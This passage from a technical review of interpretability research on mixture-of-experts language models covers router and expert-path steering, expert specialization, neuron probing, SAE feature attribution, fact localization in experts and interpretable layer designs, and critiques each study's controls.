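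Wang and colleagues used the same kind of edit to shorten reasoning. They activated an expert by setting its score just above the layer's highest and deactivated one by setting its score just below the lowest. They chose sets of experts associated with planning, reflection or restatement, and used development questions to decide which sets to edit and whether to activate or deactivate each one. Across four models and four benchmarks, the edits reduced generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points.

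Random sets of the same size made the text longer in 14 of 16 cases. But the team picked the labelled sets because they had worked on development questions, and didn't select the random sets this way. The savings on the test questions are real, but the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning labels helped. Searching over random sets and judging them on the same development questions would be a stronger control.

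### Steering whole paths

An expert path is the sequence of experts a token passes through in successive layers. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths usually had related meanings, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a Python type annotation, separated the parts of a clock time or introduced what followed. The team concludes that paths are monosemantic even though individual experts are polysemantic.

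Paths have an advantage in this comparison because they are much more specific. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share a path are likely to be similar. When the team grouped tokens across the same layers by their visible part, their blind part or the whole vector, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable in each case.

The groups differed more in variety. Ten tokens sampled from a visible-part group included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for a blind-part group. This is better evidence that routing groups different words by function.

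In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether forcing tokens onto a particular path of experts changes the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each target, they ran example tokens through the model and found the most common top expert at every layer. During generation, they added 8 to that expert's score, usually in layers 16–31, and let the router choose the other seven experts. Adding 8 multiplies the expert's weight before normalization by about 3,000.

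Steering the colon in a type annotation onto the clock-time path in layers 8–39 raised the share of digits in the following text from 0.087 to 0.792. Steering it onto a random path gave a share of 0.018, so the clock-time result was 44 times the control but about 9 times the unsteered level. The model mostly wrote strings of digits rather than valid times, so the path seems to control something closer to writing numbers than writing times.

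One test of concepts applied a path built from Chinese religion tokens to neutral English prompts. The probability of English religion words rose to about 7 times its level with a random path. Repeating the tokens used to build the path can't explain this rise, because those tokens were Chinese. However, the probability was still only 0.0083, and the generated text hardly changed. Similarly, a money path raised the probability of money words but didn't make them more common in the text.

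Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because they reinforce themselves, as when one digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. This is good evidence that a run of digits can continue after steering stops.

The model rarely starts writing about the steered concepts, so this result doesn't show that they fail to persist for lack of reinforcement. When religion words have a probability of 0.0083 per token, the chance of sampling even one in 20 tokens is about 15%. In a test of the clock-time path, by contrast, the probability of time-related tokens reached 0.457. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to steer a concept until its words were about as likely as the time-related tokens, then stop steering and see whether the topic continued.

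Concept steering was also unreliable. Among nine concepts, steering had a strong effect on religion and money, a weak effect on law, and no reliable effect on the other six. Promoting the nature path raised the probability of religion words and lowered that of nature words. How rare or distinctive a concept's words were didn't explain whether steering worked.

Adding to an expert's router score changes its weight as well as whether it runs. The usual steering gave the target expert about 96% of the total weight, compared with 42% for the top expert without steering. To separate the two effects, the team forced religion experts or random experts into the selection at fixed weights. At a weight near the natural level, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times the unsteered level, while random experts did not raise it. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among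 eight experts, the effect disappeared. The choice of expert therefore determines the direction of the effect, but the expert also needs substantial weight.

Results on other models were mixed:

| Model | Experts per token | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, compared with random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
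| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

Steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE than in OLMoE, even though half of the concepts tested in Qwen1.5-MoE had no path of their own. This doesn't fit the team's claim that a concept can be steered only if it has its own path.

Qwen3 and OLMoE weight their experts differently, which complicates the comparison. Qwen3 rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one and OLMoE does not, so the same edit raised the total weight of OLMoE's routed experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and format steering then failed. With the total held at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

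These experiments also don't show that the order of experts in a path carries meaning. Steering a whole band of middle layers worked much better than steering a few shared experts, but it would also do so if each expert affected the output independently and the effects added up. Mixing experts from several religion-like paths, or steering the same experts one layer at a time and summing the results, could distinguish between these explanations.

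### Routing by position

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with a router that is easier to inspect. It maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned centres have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each layer has 1,024 rank-1 experts. Each expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, so the unembedding matrix shows directly which words it promotes.

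Moving the token's point toward an expert's centre steered the model's output. For an expert that promotes time words such as "before" and "after", this raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. The median gain for geographic words was 56%, and eight other categories gained between 3% and 84%. Steering two experts in different layers kept most of both effects, but steering two in the same layer reduced a gain of 567% for time words to 41%. The two edits interfere because moving the point changes its similarity to every expert in the layer.

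Steering also worked on an ordinary linear router, so it doesn't require cosine routing. Adding to one expert's score in the linear router raised the probability of geographic words by up to 293%, while cosine steering raised that of time words by up to 107% in the same set of tests. These figures don't show which router is easier to steer, because the word categories and types of edit differ. The main advantage of cosine routing is that researchers can find experts from their positions without first running test prompts.

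Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. The layer uses only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts on each token, so a random one would almost never have run.

Athmaram and colleagues used a stricter control in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They compared removing a religion expert that the router had selected by itself with removing a matched expert, and found no reliable difference, perhaps because the model compensates for one missing expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak's models have at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text, so their larger effects may not carry over to models of ordinary size.

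## What individual experts represent

Forcing an expert to run shows how its output can affect a text, but not what the expert does on the tokens the router normally sends it. Researchers disagree about whether experts divide the work by subject, by type of token or in no way people can name. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers measure which experts run, while others measure what the neurons inside them respond to or what each expert adds to the layer's output.

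### Counting which experts run

Developers of the early models counted how often each expert ran on texts from different fields. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes two views based on these counts. The reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found experts that ran more often on particular subjects, while those on Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing mostly follows syntax and token identity.

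Some of the disagreement may come from how developers trained the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's experts specialize little because its developers built them from an already trained dense model. OpenMoE's experts handled a token the same way regardless of context, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too little training. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same first-layer experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

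The counts are also crude. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that someone has to choose the subjects in advance, and that every token of a maths problem then counts as maths, even if most of the problem is a story about apples. Counting also ignores the router's weights, so an expert that runs often may still contribute little.

### Superposition in a toy model

An expert that sees only part of the text has fewer features to store, so it may have less need for superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy models that compress a list of $n$ artificial features and then reconstruct it. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A router selects $k$ of $E$ experts, and each selected expert squeezes the list $x$ into $m$ numbers and expands it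 again:

$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\left((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\right)$$

The model's output is a weighted sum of these reconstructions. To measure superposition, the team calculated the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $p_e$ is how much the router uses expert $e$. The squared norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the features' vectors. Each squared length is about 1 for a fully stored feature and 0 for an ignored one, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. An expert that stores five features in two dimensions has 2.5 features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition.

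With 100 features and 20 dimensions, a dense model had the most features per dimension. The number fell as the team divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The expert models had less superposition, but they reconstructed their input less well than the dense model at every setting, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

This comparison provides little evidence about sparser routing, since the share of experts that ran stayed between 20% and 25%. The number that ran, $k$, rose from one to two to five, so an ambiguity in the measure matters. The team describes $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average weight, but the probabilities add up to $k$ and the weights add up to 1. If the team used the weights, the formula divides by $k$ once too often, and the 20-expert model's score is a fifth of what it should be.

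A second experiment ran one expert at a time and increased the total from one to three. In dense toy models, a small change in a feature's importance or rarity can abruptly change how the model stores it, which is called a phase change. For example, a feature the model ignored may get its own dimension or share one. With two or three experts, most phase changes became gradual, and features were more likely to get their own dimension. In this experiment, adding experts made routing sparser but also gave the model more capacity.

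Even in toy models, experts are often far from monosemantic. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ten experts each from ordinary random initialization, and 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature free of superposition.

### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They used probes that could read between 1 and 64 neurons to test 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and programming code. If one neuron predicts a concept as well as 64 do, the network probably has a neuron devoted to that concept. For each concept, they reported the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert.

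Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters did much worse. The gap was wider when routing was sparser. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts on each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which runs 25%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the gap between experts and dense models, because OLMoE also did better than a dense OLMo model with as many total parameters.

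But the method favours models with sparse routing in two ways. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, whereas a dense model has one MLP per layer, and the best of thousands of results will look good partly by chance. The team also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. The examples were balanced before this filtering but may not have been afterwards. If 90% of an expert's remaining examples are positive, a probe that always predicts positive gets an F1 of 0.95. Unless the team rebalanced the examples, some of the gap could come from the router's sorting rather than the neurons. Testing dense neurons on the same filtered tokens would be a simple control.

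### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues labeled several hundred whole experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each, they found the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description of its role. A second model used the description to sort 20 new passages, half from the expert and half from other experts in the same layer.

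Most descriptions scored an F1 above 0.8. Many were narrow. For example, one OLMoE expert completes chemical suffixes, another closes LaTeX brackets, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. The team concludes that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

Lasy and colleagues got an F1 of only 0.31 when they described OLMoE's experts in much the same way. The score is lower partly because only 15% of their test passages were positive. A judge who is right 80% of the time on positive and negative passages alike would score 0.80 on a balanced set but about 0.55 on theirs. The rest of the difference may be because the labels fit an expert's strongest responses better than its typical ones.

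Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to test whether the labels reflect what the experts do to the output. In "address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at "the" and promote "room". The team ranked the layer's 64 experts by their direct contribution to the target word's logit, and the labelled expert was usually first or among the top eight. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and doesn't lower the logit is automatically in the top eight, which makes first place better evidence. The team calls the test causal, but removing the expert would test more directly whether the prediction depends on it.

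### Which experts supply which features

Zhuo and colleagues let an SAE find the categories. They trained one on the output of each of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with $2^{20}$ features, or just over a million. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the value of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one contribution per expert plus a constant:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j} g_j\,(w_i^\top u_j)$$

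Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its router weight and $w_i$ is the direction the SAE reads for the feature. Suppose one expert has a router weight of 0.5 and an output that scores 6 along that direction, while another has a router weight of 0.3 and an output that scores 1. They contribute 3 and 0.3, so the first supplies 91% of the total.

In layer 30, the largest contribution averaged 51% of the positive total, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. The team defines an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20% of that feature on average, and builds a graph linking experts to the features they dominate. In each of the three layers, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts shared almost no features.

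A language model then described up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for features dominated by other experts. Front-end web code accounted for 78.6% of a second expert's descriptions, and geometry for 78.1% of a third's. Another expert had two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical fitness.

The team grouped short labels for all 128 experts and placed 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with punctuation, document structure, languages, names and identifiers rather than a subject. Both early camps were therefore partly right, even about a single layer.

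The dictionary may account for some of this concentration. Each expert adds its own patterns to the sum, and an SAE with a million features is large enough to learn the patterns of single experts. Repeating the analysis on a layer with untrained experts would show how much concentration arises without training them. The study covers only one model, and the team did not remove any experts. They suggest that removing one would mainly affect the features it dominates, and checking this would be a good test of the graph.

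### Routing and the hidden state

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical that people can interpret what experts specialize in. Because the router's scores are a linear function of the token's vector, similar vectors must get similar scores:

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x'\rVert \le \lVert W_r\rVert\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

They proved a tighter version that accounts for the directions in which real activations vary, and found the expected pattern in five models. However, very different vectors can also get similar scores. On this account, specialization comes from how the model arranges its representations, not from the router, and explaining specialization is at least as hard as explaining the representations.

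They also found that the experts a model uses often don't correspond to the meaning of the text. They took solutions that many models had written to 30 competition maths problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem from two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems from the same model. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts, but the experts used for each diverged once the model began answering the question.

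These results conflict with expert labels less than the paper's title suggests. Vectors can be similar because they encode the same subject, so a geometric explanation of routing is compatible with an expert that specialises in Java. The 60% figure is evidence against experts for particular problems, but every text in that test was about maths, so an expert in geometry or algebra could still exist. Wang and colleagues also counted which experts ran, but Zhuo and colleagues showed that an expert can run without contributing much.

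The studies disagree more substantially about how many topics an expert covers. Lasy and colleagues found about 11 topics per expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, while Zhuo and colleagues found that most experts in Qwen3 concentrated on a few. Lasy and colleagues looked at features that attract tokens to an expert, whereas Zhuo and colleagues looked at features in the expert's output. Qwen3 also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, so each may need to cover less. Applying both methods to the same layer would show which difference matters.

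### Finding facts in experts

If experts specialize, a fact might depend on only a few of them. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by limiting which experts could run in Qwen1.5-MoE, which combines shared experts with four routed ones per token:

| Experts allowed to run | Right answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared only | 3% |
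| Highest-ranked routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared and second-ranked | 4% |
| Shared and highest-ranked | 82% |
| Shared and all four routed (normal) | 85% |

The team concludes that shared experts do basic work, such as recognizing entities, and routed experts add specific knowledge. The table shows that the model needs both, but not that they divide the work this way. Removing the shared experts from every layer probably damages most of what the model does, not only its recall of facts.

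Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, adapted activation patching to single experts. They added noise to the subject, then restored either a whole expert layer's output at the end of the prompt or only one expert's part of it. For expert $e$, they added

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

to the layer's output in the noised run, where $c_e$ is the expert's weighted output, or zero if it didn't run. Each run kept its own choice of experts in that layer.

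In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output raised the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 0.90 logits, and restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46. Using the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help (−0.03), so the effect depends on the fact. In layer 19 of Mixtral, the selected expert helped less than the other active expert. The two experts that ran in the clean prompt had to be restored together, and restoring this pair helped more than restoring other pairs from the same two runs, by an average of 0.18 logits.

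These experts probably don't store the facts. In dense transformers, MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's last token, but Lu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt. They also considered only experts that ran on at least half of their test facts, so expert 69 is more likely to help write out answers in general. Patching experts at the subject's last token would match the work on dense models more closely.

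Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked each question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts with higher router weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. They excluded experts that many questions use. Disabling about 20 of some 6,000 experts made more than 40% of previously correct answers wrong.

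That is a large effect for so few experts, but most answers remained correct, and the team itself concludes that knowledge in these models is redundant and widely spread. The method also averages router weights over both the question and the answer. Correct answers contain different words from wrong ones, so some selected experts may help write the answer's words without retrieving the fact. Using only the router weights from the question would avoid this.

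### Layers designed to be readable

Other researchers have redesigned the expert layer so that its parts are easier to interpret without an SAE. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, note that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off. Their design, MoE-X, turns off even more neurons by using ReLU, which sets negative activations to exactly zero, and a router that favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons.

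They trained small models on records of chess games, where the true position of the pieces is known. Coverage measures how well the best single neurons identify facts about the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover it. All the models had the same number of active parameters:

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 design | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
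| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard mixture of experts does better than the dense model, and MoE-X further improves reconstruction by a large margin but barely improves coverage. ReLU experts account for most of the reconstruction gain, since adding them alone raises reconstruction to 0.829. ReLU didn't help the dense model, so the benefit seems to depend on having experts.

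Monet, an earlier design with many small experts intended to be monosemantic, scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't specialize independently because its router calculates their scores jointly. One chess test by the developers of a rival design isn't enough to judge how well Monet works on language.

On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for a standard mixture of experts. The larger one did slightly better than its standard counterpart (14.78 against 15.43), so the design does not consistently hurt performance. Both MoE-X models beat GPT-2 models but used about 50% more active parameters.

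In a standard layer, every expert can write to the whole residual stream, so the outputs of different experts overlap. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (MoWE; Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 768 experts that each read the whole vector but write to only one of its 768 coordinates. The router selects 38 experts per token. Ternovtsii and Bilak's rank-1 experts also write along a single direction each, but those directions can overlap.

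To test whether people could read the coordinates, a language model described each one from passages where it was most active. The team then measured specificity,

$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

where $r$ is how well the description fits new passages for the same coordinate and $q$ is how well a description of a different coordinate fits them. As a control, they rotated the vectors at random, which keeps the information but mixes the coordinates:

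| Model | Evaluation loss | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

MoWE's coordinates were about as specific as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model (0.489). MoWE's loss was slightly lower than the dense model's but 0.197 nats higher than the standard mixture of experts' (about 22% higher perplexity). The standard mixture had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation, which may explain part of this gap.

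The coordinates of the standard mixture of experts were no easier to read than random directions. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who probed neurons inside each expert, before the layer adds the experts' outputs together. Mankash and colleagues therefore compared MoWE with the least readable part of a standard layer. Also, at most 38 of MoWE's coordinates are active on any token, and rarely active units tend to be easier to describe. Scoring the neurons inside the standard model's experts in the same way would show how much readability MoWE gains in exchange for its higher loss.
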